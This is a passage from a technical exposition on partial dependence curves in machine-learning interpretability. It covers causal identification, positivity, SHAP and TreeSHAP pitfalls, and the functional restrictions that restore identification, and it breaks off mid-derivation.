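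Zhao and Hastie noticed that the PD formula is exactly the back-door adjustment formula of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

$$E\big[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = \int E\big[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C\big]\, dP(x_C).$$

They call this a curious coincidence, since Friedman had proposed PD for looking at fitted models.

To see what the equality takes, let $Y(x_S)$ be the outcome that an individual would have if somebody set the feature of interest to $x_S$. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, go through the derivation one step at a time. In the present notation it is

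$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(x_S)] &= \int E\big[Y(x_S) \mid X_C = x_C\big]\, dP(x_C) \\
&= \int E\big[Y(x_S) \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C\big]\, dP(x_C) \\
&= \int E\big[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C\big]\, dP(x_C).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the law of total expectation. The second requires no unmeasured confounding, which means that among individuals with the same $X_C$, those with $X_S = x_S$ do not differ systematically from the rest in what their outcome would be at $x_S$. The third requires consistency, which means that if an individual actually has $X_S = x_S$, their observed outcome is $Y(x_S)$.

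The second line also needs overlap. If nobody with a certain $x_C$ can have $X_S = x_S$, the mean inside the integral is undefined, as Zivich and colleagues note, even though the mean in the first line still makes sense. A causal model therefore gives the missing number a meaning but does not determine its value. Researchers have overlooked this requirement even in formal work. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) discusses results for causal graphs that assume every combination has positive probability, and argues that an earlier proof ignored this assumption and is not valid once it is imposed. Pfister and Bühlmann say that the curve $E_{\mathrm{do}(T=t)}[Y]$ is identified only on the support of $T$. If they mean that it is identified at every $t$ in the support, they too need overlap. For example, having no lift is in the support of the lift feature, but the value of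 the curve there is still not identified.

### What a causal reading requires beyond identification

Even where overlap holds and the data determine the whole ground-truth PD, the PD may not be a causal effect. Consistency can fail when there are several ways of having the same feature value. *Examining the causal mediating role of brain pathology*, a study of diabetes and cognitive impairment, discusses this problem for its own exposure. One person may have diabetes from lack of exercise and another from a poor diet, and if the two lead to different outcomes, "the outcome with diabetes" isn't well defined. The study still leans towards accepting consistency. Similarly, taking the lift out of an existing building may affect the rent differently from building without one.

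Zhao and Hastie use Pearl's back-door criterion to choose the remaining features, $X_C$. The criterion works on a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It requires that no feature in $X_C$ be a consequence of $X_S$, and that $X_C$ block every back-door path between $X_S$ and $Y$. A back-door path is a chain of arrows connecting $X_S$ and $Y$, each pointing either way, that includes an arrow into $X_S$. Such a path usually runs through a common cause, and including that cause in $X_C$ blocks it.

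Including more features can do harm, however. One of their diagrams contains the path $X_1 \leftarrow X_3 \rightarrow X_4 \leftarrow X_5 \rightarrow Y$, where $X_4$ is a common effect of $X_3$ and $X_5$. Among individuals with the same $X_4$, the two causes become associated even if they are independent overall, so averaging with $X_4$ alone in $X_C$ opens a path that was closed before. The same diagram contains a feature that both $X_1$ and $Y$ influence. Such features often predict the outcome very well, so someone building a predictive model has good reason to include them.

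Consequences of $X_S$ cause trouble even in a randomised experiment. Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide which employees take a training course ($X_S = 1$). Within a year it promotes 80% of those who took the course and 20% of those who did not ($X_C = 1$ for a promotion). Mean monthly pay in euros is

$$m^*(x_S, x_C) = 3000 - 100\,x_S + 500\,x_C,$$

where the 100 euros are a deduction for the cost of the course. All four combinations occur, so the PD is identified. Half of all employees get a promotion, which gives $v_S(0) = 3250$ and $v_S(1) = 3150$. According to the PD the course costs people 100 euros a month. But if everybody took it, 80% would get promotions and mean pay would be 3,300, and if nobody did, mean pay would be 3,100. The total effect is a gain of 200 euros.

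Promotion is a mediator, a feature through which $X_S$ affects the outcome. The PD holds the share promoted at 50% for every value of $X_S$, so it leaves out any effect the course has through promotion. If nothing unmeasured influences both promotion and pay, the PD gives the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the course with promotion fixed. Here the difference between the two groups' average pay gives the correct total effect, even though it uses the same conditional average that Friedman rejected for mixing effects.

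Zhao and Hastie find such a reversal in real data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices tend to rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but in the curves from their random forest, prices fall with distance, mostly very close to the centre. They suggest that living near the centre is itself worth paying for, but that central areas have drawbacks, such as more crime, which the model holds fixed. They are willing to read the PD for air pollution in the same data causally, on the assumption that pollution causes none of the other features. Three different models give curves that are roughly flat up to a fairly high concentration of nitrogen oxides and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding, and they say that their assumptions about the causal structure rest on their subjective judgement.

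They say a causal reading requires a good predictive model, domain knowledge about the causal structure, and suitable plots. The predictive model is meant to ensure that $\hat m$ is close to the law behind the data, but it can't do that off the support, where the linear model and the tree for the city disagree.

### Impossible combinations and absent ones

A combination of feature values may be missing from a data set because it is impossible or because the sample happens not to include it. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, call these structural and practical violations of positivity. Practical violations don't prevent identification, but they are very common when a feature is continuous, because a finite sample contains hardly any of the exact pairs that a PD average uses.

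Data alone can't show whether a cell is empty by chance or because no one in the population could fall in it. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in four groups, and in one group all 15 people took the action under study. They consider two explanations: members of this group can't avoid the action, or each has a 1% chance of avoiding it and the sample was "unlucky". (An empty cell would be likely even in the second case. With 15 people its chance is $0.99^{15}$, about 86%, and the group would need about 300 members to bring that down to 5%.) They conclude that telling the two apart takes background knowledge. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a paper on churchgoing and well-being, describes positivity as the only one of the three causal assumptions that researchers can check directly. Researchers can check directly whether a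 cell is empty, but not why it is empty.

The distinction between the two kinds isn't always clear either. Zivich and colleagues mention patients allergic to penicillin, who should never receive it but sometimes do by mistake. By the theorem, those mistakes are enough for identification, though nobody would want to base an estimate on them.

In the air-pollution studies that Zhang and colleagues discuss, location varies on a finer scale than the measured pollution, which leaves gaps that sampling more people will not fill. The violation is therefore structural. Zhang and colleagues' own estimator requires some variation in exposure at each location, and they show that without it the definition of the dose-response curve can become ambiguous. Yet no physical law fixes a street's pollution at its present level, which could change if, for example, a factory closed.

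Bao and Schomaker's case is harder to classify. They use data from a trial with HIV-positive children in Zambia and Uganda who took the drug efavirenz, and ask how the risk of viral failure depends on the drug's concentration in the blood. They want a curve from 0 to 6 milligrams per litre, but most of the data lie between about 1 and 3.5. Doctors choose a dose, not a concentration, and the concentration a dose produces depends on genes, among other things. Children who clear the drug slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations at any acceptable dose. Children who clear it fast rarely reach very high concentrations at standard doses, and hardly any doctor would prescribe the far larger dose that might get them there. Missed doses also cause low readings, so a low concentration can arise in more than one way, which puts consistency in doubt as well as positivity.

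### Is the curve a meaningful target?

If some of the combinations in the average are impossible, one answer is that the ground-truth PD is not worth asking for. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, gives the example of hysterectomy for people born without a uterus, and holds that the causal effect is undefined for them. Molnar and colleagues' example of a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms is similar. We can write down a Markov kernel that gives this person a risk of heart disease, but no fact about the world would make one number better than another. If the population includes infants, the PD for height at 2 metres includes such numbers in its average, and calling it "not identified" suggests that it has an unknown true value. Bao and Schomaker make the more practical objection that a concentration many children can't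 reach is of little use as a guide to treatment. They prefer a curve based on moving each child to the nearest attainable level.

The other answer is that people often want to know about things that have not happened, sometimes for that very reason. A city considering repealing its building rule wants to know what flats in tall buildings without lifts would rent for. A regulator wants to know what cleaner air would do in a place that has never had it. Scientific laws also apply well beyond the conditions under which people discovered them. Pfister and Bühlmann's example is the gravitational constant, which physicists can measure in a laboratory and then use to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket.

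The two answers fit different cases, and we can't tell from the joint distribution which case we are in, because it gives probability zero to both the tall flat without a lift and the 4-kilogram adult. The cases differ in whether anyone can describe a change that would bring the combination about. Repealing a rule or closing a factory is such a change, though it has to be specific enough to settle, for instance, whether the lift was removed or never built. No such change exists for the 4-kilogram adult, so it is sensible to change the question, say by averaging only over adults' weights. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes all such changes to the question as giving up some closeness to the original target in return for identifiability. Little is lost in this case, because the original target averaged over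 impossible people and so was hardly meaningful.

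## Why explaining a fitted model needs no such condition

A fitted model returns a value even for inputs that never occur, so we can compute its PD no matter how strongly the features depend on one another.

### Querying the model

The only unknown left is the marginal distribution of the remaining features, $X_C$. To approximate it, we need a list of $X_C$ values, which Liu and colleagues call background data. The list doesn't have to include the feature of interest, because the calculation overwrites that column. For the lift's PD, a register of building heights would be enough. The dependence between lifts and heights is in how they are paired, which the calculation never uses.

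Suppose the model is already fixed and its output is bounded, as the output of any tree ensemble is. If the background rows are independent draws, then so are the numbers $\hat m(x_S, X_C^{(i)})$, and by the law of large numbers their average converges to the model PD. The typical error after $n$ rows is

$$\frac{\sigma(x_S)}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \sigma^2(x_S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat m(x_S, X_C)\big).$$

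For flats without a lift, the decision tree from the city predicts 900 or 1,200 euros with equal probability, so $\sigma$ is 150 euros. The typical error is 15 euros with 100 background flats and 1.50 euros with 10,000. The convergence holds at every $x_S$, not just at almost every one as in the identification theorem, because $\hat m$ has a definite value at each input.

### From the model to the regression function

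For a fixed bounded function, Liu and colleagues' estimator converges to that function's PD whatever the distribution of the features. To reach the ground-truth PD, they also need the fitted model, now written $\hat m_n$ because it changes with the sample size $n$, to converge uniformly to $m^*$. Their proof shows where this assumption enters, by splitting the total error with the triangle inequality:

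$$
\begin{aligned}
\big|\hat v_S(x_S) - v_S^{m^*}(x_S)\big| \le{}& \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\hat m_n(x_S, X_C^{(i)}) - m^*(x_S, X_C^{(i)})\big| \\
&+ \Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n m^*(x_S, X_C^{(i)}) - v_S^{m^*}(x_S)\Big|.
\end{aligned}
$$

The term on the bottom line is sampling error, which vanishes as before. The term on the top line is the model's error on the altered rows. When $x_S$ is "no lift", about half of those rows describe tall buildings without lifts. The assumption requires the model to predict correctly for such buildings too, although no flat in the city provides any information about them.

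Uniform convergence is stronger than necessary, because it would be enough for the error at $x_S$ to vanish on average over the marginal distribution of $X_C$. The usual checks of predictive accuracy don't measure this average either, because a test set contains only feature combinations that occur. Suppose tall flats without lifts would rent for 1,300 euros. The linear model gives the right mean for every existing flat, so no test set would reveal the error. Yet its PD without a lift is 1,000 euros, whereas the true value is $0.5 \cdot 900 + 0.5 \cdot 1{,}300 = 1{,}100$ euros.

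### Models that agree on the data

In the binary example at $\varepsilon = 0$, the two features are always equal, and the mean outcome is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. Take two models that reproduce both means and return $\tfrac12$ at $(1,0)$. They differ only at $(0,1)$, where one returns 0 and the other 1:

| Output at $(0,1)$ | Model PD at $X_1 = 0$ | Model PD at $X_1 = 1$ | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
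| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each curve correctly describes the partial dependence of its own model. The data give no reason to prefer either one as an estimate of the true regression function's partial dependence, and a larger sample would only give more evidence that both models fit.

One response is to look at many models. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws a PD curve for every model in a Rashomon set, a collection of models that predict about equally well, and treats agreement among the curves as strong evidence about the underlying phenomenon. Disagreement is informative, since contrasts of 0.75 and 0.25 from equally accurate models show that accuracy doesn't determine the contrast. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all extrapolate in the same way. Every additive model that reproduces the city's three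 mean rents must predict 1,100 euros for the missing flat, which makes the effect of the lift exactly 100 euros. A collection of such models would therefore agree perfectly on that effect, whatever the missing flat's true rent was.

The same problem affects explanations of single predictions. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In the version that uses PD, the value for the first of two features is

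$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac12\big[\hat m(x_1,x_2) - v_2(x_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v_1(x_1) - v_\varnothing\big],$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two PD functions and $v_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. Each bracket is the change from fixing the first feature at its actual value, once with the second feature already fixed and once without.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, point out that two models can be equal on the whole support and still give different SHAP values at a point inside it. A flat with a lift in a tall building is such a point. The linear model and the tree both predict 1,200 euros for it, and both have an average prediction of 1,060. But for tall buildings, $v_2$ includes the output for the impossible flat, so it is $0.4 \cdot 1100 + 0.6 \cdot 1200 = 1160$ in the linear model and 1,200 in the tree.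 The lift's SHAP value is therefore 40 euros in the linear model and 20 in the tree.

(SHAP values can also change with the correlation when nobody disputes the function. Hiabu and colleagues use $m(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with standardised features. The PD for the first feature is $x_1$ under any correlation $\rho$, but the SHAP value is $x_1 + x_1x_2 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is zero at the point $(1, -0.7)$, though the function clearly depends on $x_1$ there.)

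Equally good models can get different explanations, and whether this is a defect depends on whether anyone will use the model off the support. If the city repeals its building rule and a letting agency prices the new flats with its old software, the linear model will predict 1,100 euros for a tall flat without a lift and the tree will predict 1,200. The explanations differ because the models differ on such flats. If no such flat ever appears, the difference may not matter to anybody, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) complain in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*.

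*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) compares two models that give the same outputs on all real data. One uses gender openly, and the other has no formal dependence on it. The SHAP value for gender is zero in the second model, even though both have the same gender bias in practice. The paper argues for explanations that use only combinations of feature values found in the data, which has its own drawbacks. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) show in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that someone can also deliberately make a model's PD plots misleading by altering its predictions off the support.

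### When dependence spoils the algorithm

The model PD is well defined under any dependence, but some programs meant to compute it don't do so correctly. Direct averaging is slow, so for tree-based models people often use a shortcut from Friedman's 2001 paper. At each split on a feature being averaged out, the shortcut follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training rows that went each way, instead of rerunning the tree on altered rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for SHAP values, uses the same approximation.

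The trouble is that the rows at a split have already passed the splits above it. Their shares therefore reflect a conditional distribution, and which one depends on the order of the splits. Liu and colleagues prove that this matters with two features that are each either low or high:

| | $X_2$ low | $X_2$ high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ low | probability 0.2, output 10 | probability 0.1, output −5 |
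| $X_1$ high | probability 0.1, output −5 | probability 0.6, output 10 |

Two trees produce exactly these outputs, one splitting on $X_1$ first and the other on $X_2$ first. For a case with both features low, the correct PD for $X_1$ uses the marginal distribution of $X_2$, which is low with probability 0.3, so it equals $0.3 \cdot 10 + 0.7 \cdot (-5) = -0.5$. In the tree that splits on $X_1$ first, the shortcut uses only the rows where $X_1$ is low. Two thirds of those have a low $X_2$, so the result is 5.

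| | Splits on $X_1$ first | Splits on $X_2$ first | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD for $X_1$ | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| PD for $X_2$ | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| SHAP value of $X_1$ | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 |

The two SHAP values have opposite signs although the trees compute the same function. More data don't help, because the shares converge to the wrong probabilities. All four combinations occur in this example, so missing data don't cause this.

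Although a training algorithm produces only one of the two trees, the other can still be relevant. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a pair of trees that score almost equally on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose splits, so either could easily have been the result. Yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in the two trees for at least 27% of the data points. The interventional variant of TreeSHAP avoids this problem by averaging over background rows. The two variants give different results whenever features are correlated (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Users may choose between them without realising it, because the tree explainer in the Python package SHAP uses the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise, according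 to the package's documentation.

Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, FastPD, computes the ordinary sample average exactly but reorganises the work. A tree assigns a constant $c_j$ to each of its leaves, and each leaf covers a rectangle $A_j$ of feature values. The average can therefore run over leaves instead of rows:

$$\hat v_S(x_S) = \sum_j c_j\, \mathbb{1}\{x_S \in A_j^S\}\; \hat P\big(X_C \in A_j^C\big),$$

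where $A_j^S$ and $A_j^C$ are the rectangle's sides for the two groups of features, and $\hat P$ is the share of all background rows that satisfy the condition. FastPD works out which rows would reach each leaf if one ignored the splits on $X_S$. It stores these lists once and reuses them for every prediction. In a test with 8,000 background rows and 8,000 predictions, FastPD took 1.26 seconds. The two methods whose running time grows with the product of these numbers took about five minutes and nearly four hours.

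Liu and colleagues tested the path-dependent shortcut on boosted trees fitted to 96 public data sets. They split each model into main effects and interactions, and measured the importance of each part by its average absolute size. The path-dependent method's importance values differed from those of full-sample FastPD by more than 30% in 33 data sets. FastPD with only 50 background rows was off by that much in 18 data sets, and with 100 rows in 9. These small-sample errors come from sampling and shrink as one adds rows, but adding rows does not remove the path-dependent method's error when features are dependent.

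One of their examples uses census data on whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the FastPD estimate, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the predictions for husbands of prime working age, and was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut's estimate was zero for both, which would suggest that age matters equally for husbands and wives.

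Correcting the algorithm brings the curve closer to the fitted model, but not necessarily to the true regression function. In simulations with correlations of 0.3 and 0.7, FastPD tracked the fitted model's main effect well, but the gap between that effect and the true one was wider at the higher correlation.

### Surrogate models

FastPD works only for trees. For a neural network, one could train a simpler, tree-based surrogate to imitate the network and run FastPD on that. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the standard method, which is to fit the surrogate to the original model's predictions on the training inputs. Liu and colleagues warn that this extra approximation brings back the difficulties of estimating the ground-truth PD.

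For example, suppose the city's linear model is the black box, and we train a surrogate tree on its predictions for existing flats. The tree can learn the values 900, 1,000 and 1,200 perfectly and still return 1,200 for tall flats without lifts, where the black box returns 1,100. The surrogate's PD then gives the lift an effect of 50 euros, half the black box's 100, and comparing the two models on existing flats would not reveal the error. The black box now takes the place of the regression function, because we want its average over combinations of features that are missing from the surrogate's training data.

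Here, however, the black box can supply the missing values. If we draw the surrogate's training inputs from the product of the marginals rather than the original data, they include tall flats without lifts, which the black box labels 1,100. Overlap then holds by construction. We can't do the same for the regression function, because we can't observe the rent of a flat that nobody has built. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) similarly argues that when a surrogate imitates a model near a single case, the choice of training points controls where it does so, and therefore what its explanations mean.

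### Explanations as predictors

Even an exact set of PD curves may be a poor summary of how a model behaves on real data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test this by turning explanations back into predictions. For PD, they read each feature's curve at the feature's observed value, add these values, and adjust only the overall level. They compare the sums with the model's predictions on held-out rows using $R^2$, the share of the variation in those predictions that the sums reproduce. Their study covers 13 real data sets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of model (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines).

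They prove that if all features are independent, the sum of PD curves is the best additive summary of a model in the least-squares sense. Under independence, a feature's PD is also the model's average output given that feature, and whatever the curves leave out is interaction that no additive summary could capture. With dependent features this can fail. In the city, the rule "900, plus 100 for a lift, plus 200 for a tall building" reproduces the decision tree on every existing flat. But the tree's PD curves add 50 for a lift and 240 for a tall building, and their sum gives 910, 960 and 1,200 instead of 900, 1,000 and 1,200. Doubling the lift's curve and multiplying the height's curve by five sixths makes the fit perfect.

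Selbæk and Hammer use this kind of rescaling to test for dependence. With independent features, choosing the best multiplier for each PD curve should not increase $R^2$, and for three of the four kinds of model the change was within 0.4% of zero. For random forests it was slightly negative. When all pairs of features had correlation 0.3, $R^2$ increased by between about 1% and 2.4%. At correlation 0.85, it increased by 4% for random forests and 7% for boosted trees, but by 38% for support vector machines and 59% for neural networks.

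They suggest that the difference comes from extrapolation. A tree's output always stays within the range of its leaf values, but a neural network can return much larger or smaller numbers at combinations of feature values far from the data, which distort its PD curves. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Selbæk and Hammer also compare PD with SHAP, after smoothing the SHAP values into one curve per feature. SHAP's $R^2$ was lower than PD's in all five artificial designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the 13 real data sets it was 0.096 higher on average, and higher on 12 of them. They attribute this reversal to dependence alone. But the real data differ from the artificial data in other ways too, so the experiments that vary only the correlation are better evidence.

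Much of SHAP's lead seems to come from scale. With the best multipliers, PD's average on the real data rises from 0.702 to 0.805 and SHAP's from 0.798 to 0.823, leaving a gap of only 0.018. PD's improvement of about 15% is also hard to reconcile with Selbæk and Hammer's estimate that leaving curves unscaled loses 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data, though a few very poor fits may dominate the average. They left out one data set because the PD curves of a support vector machine predicted its output far worse than a constant would have, and they acknowledge that this removed a clear real example of the failure they were studying.

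In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the two TreeSHAP variants differed in $R^2$ by only 0.0004. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' benchmark results on 33 data sets, because Selbæk and Hammer smooth the SHAP values into curves and average the scores over data sets, which can hide large differences in individual explanations.

A low score in their test also doesn't make a PD curve wrong about its model. The test uses only rows that occur, while the PD by design also averages over combinations that don't. The average lift effect in the city's tree is 50 euros over all combinations of lift and height, although 100 euros better describes the tree's predictions for existing flats.

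## Restrictions on the regression function that restore identification

When some feature combinations never occur, the ground-truth PD can still be identified if we know enough about the form of the regression function to relate its values at the missing combinations to its values where there are data. Continuity is enough only for gaps of zero width. Linearity, a polynomial form and additivity can each work for much wider gaps, and the same test applies to all three.

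### A test for linear spaces of functions

Suppose $m^*$ belongs to a linear space $\mathcal F$ of functions defined at every point used to compute the PD. Linearity means that sums and scalar multiples of functions in $\mathcal F$ are also in $\mathcal F$. A function $h$ is "zero on the data" if $h(X) = 0$ with probability one.

> *Test.* If $m^*$ can be any function in $\mathcal F$, then $v_S$ is identified if and only if every $h$ in $\mathcal F$ that is zero on the data has zero partial dependence.

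(As in the overlap theorem, a set of $x_S$ values with probability zero doesn't count.)

To see why, take two functions in $\mathcal F$ that fit the same joint distribution. Their difference $h$ is zero on the data and belongs to $\mathcal F$. Because the PD is an average, the difference between their PD curves is the PD of $h$. So if every such $h$ has zero PD, all the candidates share one curve. Conversely, suppose some such $h$ has a nonzero PD. Then $m^* + c\,h$ fits the data as well as $m^*$ for any number $c$, and its PD curve differs from that of $m^*$ by $c$ times the PD of $h$.

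If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions, the test reduces to the overlap condition. A smaller $\mathcal F$ leaves fewer functions $h$ that could prevent identification.

### Linear functions and polynomials

In a linear model, a function that is zero on the data has the form $h(x) = a + b\,x_S + c^\top x_C$. Its mean is zero, so $a + c^\top E[X_C] = -b\,E[X_S]$, and therefore its PD is

$$a + b\,x_S + c^\top E[X_C] = b\,\big(x_S - E[X_S]\big).$$

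This is zero for all $x_S$ only if $b = 0$. The PD of a linear $m^*$ is thus identified unless the remaining features determine $X_S$ exactly through a linear formula (perfect collinearity). For example, a person's age in a survey equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth (ignoring months). If a data set contains all three, no amount of data will separate their linear effects. Collinearity among the remaining features alone does not prevent identification. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ are always equal, $h = x_2 - x_3$ is zero on the data, and its PD for $X_1$ is also zero because $E[X_2] = E[X_3]$.

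A polynomial regression function of any degree is identified if the support of the features contains an open region, however thin or small. If a polynomial $h$ is zero with probability one, then by continuity it is zero on the whole support. Along any straight line through a point inside the open region, $h$ is a polynomial in one variable that is zero on an interval, so it has infinitely many roots and is zero on the whole line. Every point lies on some such line, so $h$ is zero everywhere. The two-block distribution and the disc both satisfy this condition on the support.

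A circle contains no such open region. If a pair of features is uniform on the unit circle, $h = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ is zero on the data, but its PD for the first feature is $x_1^2 - \tfrac12$. Restricting the regression function to be linear still identifies its PD on the circle, because no straight line contains the circle.

Estimating the PD accurately under the polynomial restriction requires a very precise fit. Let $X_C$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $X_S = X_C + E$, where $E$ is independent noise, uniform on $[-0.05, 0.05]$. The polynomial $(x_S - x_C)^2$ never exceeds 0.0025 on the data, but its PD is $\tfrac13$ at $x_S = 0$ and $\tfrac1{12}$ at $x_S = \tfrac12$. An error of at most 0.0025 in the fit can therefore change the difference in PD between these two points by 0.25.

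The magnification grows without limit as the degree increases. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the unit square as closely as we like, but the two-block distribution identifies the PD of every polynomial and not of every continuous function. Anyone who fits a cubic on a thin band and reads off the PD is assuming that the true regression function is cubic, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness.

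### Additive functions

Additivity leaves the shape of each part open and restricts only how the parts combine:

$$m^*(x) = g(x_S) + k(x_C).$$

An additive regression function $g(x_S) + k(x_C)$ rules out interactions between the feature of interest and the others, but lets the others interact freely inside $k$. If such a function is zero on the data, the calculation for linear models gives its PD as $g(x_S) - E[g(X_S)]$, which is zero only if $g$ is constant. The PD curve is therefore identified if and only if no non-constant function of $X_S$ equals a function of $X_C$ with probability one.

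Suppose the features have a density that is positive on a connected open region and zero outside it. Then $g(x_S) = -k(x_C)$ can hold throughout the region only if $g$ is constant. Inside any small rectangle in the region, every value of $x_S$ occurs with every value of $x_C$, so we can change $x_S$ while holding $x_C$ fixed. This leaves $k(x_C)$ unchanged, so $g$ must be constant on the rectangle. Overlapping rectangles connect any two parts of the region, and their constants must agree where they overlap, so $g$ is constant throughout. The curve is therefore identified however narrow the region is, including on the winding band of the simulated exposure $T = \sin(\pi S) + E$.

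The region doesn't have to be connected as long as its pieces share enough values. Suppose one block of data has $x_S$ between 0 and 0.6 and $x_C$ between 0 and 0.4, and another has $x_S$ between 0.4 and 1 and $x_C$ between 0.6 and 1. The blocks don't touch, but $g$ is constant on $[0, 0.6]$ and on $[0.4, 1]$, and these ranges overlap, so $g$ is constant on $[0, 1]$. The three kinds of flat in the city are linked in the same way. Low buildings occur with and without lifts, and flats with lifts occur in low and tall buildings. All additive models that fit the city's rents therefore agree on the effect of a lift.

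In the binary example at $\varepsilon = 0$ there is no link, because only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur. The function $h = x_1 - x_2$ is additive and zero at both points, but its PD for the first feature is $x_1 - \tfrac12$. Additivity forces the two missing means, $a$ at $(0,1)$ and $b$ at $(1,0)$, to sum to 1. The contrast $(1 + b - a)/2$ then equals $b$, which can still be any number.

The two-block distribution, where both features are below $\tfrac12$ or both are above it, fails for the same reason. Take

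$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb 1\{x_1 > \tfrac12\} - \mathbb 1\{x_2 > \tfrac12\}.$$

On the data, either both indicators are 0 or both are 1, so $h$ is zero there. But its partial dependence for the first feature is $-\tfrac12$ on the left half and $+\tfrac12$ on the right. Additivity therefore determines the shape of the curve within each half, but not how far one half lies above the other.

Requiring $g$ and $k$ to be continuous removes this failure. If $h$ is zero on the data, $g$ is constant on each half, and a continuous $g$ can't jump at $\tfrac12$. So continuity and additivity together are enough for identification with this distribution, though neither is enough alone. But this result depends on the single point where the blocks touch. Replacing the jump in each indicator with a steep but continuous rise between 0.49 and 0.51 gives a new $h$ that differs from zero for only about 4% of the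 population, yet adding it still lifts most of the right half by 1 relative to the left.

If a gap separates the blocks, continuity no longer restores identification. Suppose the data lie in $[0, 0.4]^2$ and $[0.6, 1]^2$, with half of the probability in each. Let $r$ be a smooth function that is 0 up to 0.4, rises to 1 by 0.6 and stays there. Then $r(x_1) - r(x_2)$ is zero on the data, but its PD is $r(x_1) - \tfrac12$.

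Econometricians have faced the same problem with sums of unknown functions. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) writes a conditional mean as the sum of two unknown functions of variables that may be dependent. The sum does not generally determine the two functions, but it does so up to constants under a condition on the variables' joint support, which the paper takes from Newey and colleagues (1999).

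### Marginal integration

A method can assume additivity without using it to fill gaps. Marginal integration, which Boente and Martínez credit to Tjøstheim and Auestad (1994) and to Linton and Nielsen (1995), is an example. Its first step, estimating the whole regression function, uses a flexible smoother that ignores additivity. Only the second step, averaging the estimate over $x_C$ with some distribution $Q_C$, relies on it, because for an additive function

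$$\int m^*(x_S, x_C)\, dQ_C(x_C) = g(x_S) + \int k(x_C)\, dQ_C(x_C),$$

which is $g$ plus a constant.

*Uniform Bahadur Representation for Local Polynomial Estimates of M-Regression* (Kong, Linton and Xia, 2007) analyses the version in which $Q_C$ is the marginal distribution of the remaining features. The integral is then the PD formula, and the estimator is the usual sample average over altered rows. So econometricians were computing PD curves of local smoothers several years before Friedman's paper, and their target was the true function from the start.

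A local smoother estimates $m^*$ at a point from the outcomes nearby. Where there are none, it has nothing to work with, and additivity can't help because it enters only in the second step. This is why Boente and Martínez require the averaging region to lie inside the support of the data, and why Kong and colleagues assume a density that is strictly positive on the whole unit cube. The variance formula in Kong and colleagues also shows what happens as the density falls. For a conditional mean, the variance at $x_S$ is proportional to

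$$\int \frac{f_C(x_C)^2\,\sigma^2(x_S, x_C)}{f(x_S, x_C)}\, dx_C,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome given the features. The joint density $f$ is in the denominator, so combinations that are common under the marginal distribution but rare in the data make the estimate very noisy.

Since any $Q_C$ gives $g$ up to a constant, we can choose one that stays inside the data. In the winding band, all exposures from 0.7 to 1.25 occur with every $S$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so averaging over those values of $S$ gives the shape of the curve from 0.7 to 1.25. Other rectangles give other pieces of the curve, which we can join where they overlap, as in the proof above. We can choose $Q_C$ this freely only because the regression function is additive. If the features interact, different choices of $Q_C$ can give curves of different shapes, and in general only the marginal distribution of $X_C$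 gives the PD.

The first step is also hard with many features because it does not use the additive structure. Kong and colleagues require $3d < 2p + 5$, where $d$ is the number of features and $p$ is the degree of the smoother's local polynomials. With ten features, the degree would have to be at least 13.

### Integrating a slope

Zhang and colleagues recover the whole curve by working with slopes instead of levels. In their notation $T$ is the feature of interest, $S$ stands for the remaining features, $\mu(t,s)$ is the regression function, and $m(t) = E[\mu(t,S)]$ is its PD. If we may exchange the derivative and the average, the slope of the PD is

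$$m'(t) = E\Big[\frac{\partial \mu(t,S)}{\partial t}\Big].$$

This average runs over everybody's $S$, including values that never occur with $t$. Zhang and colleagues assume that it equals the average over those values of $S$ that do occur with $t$:

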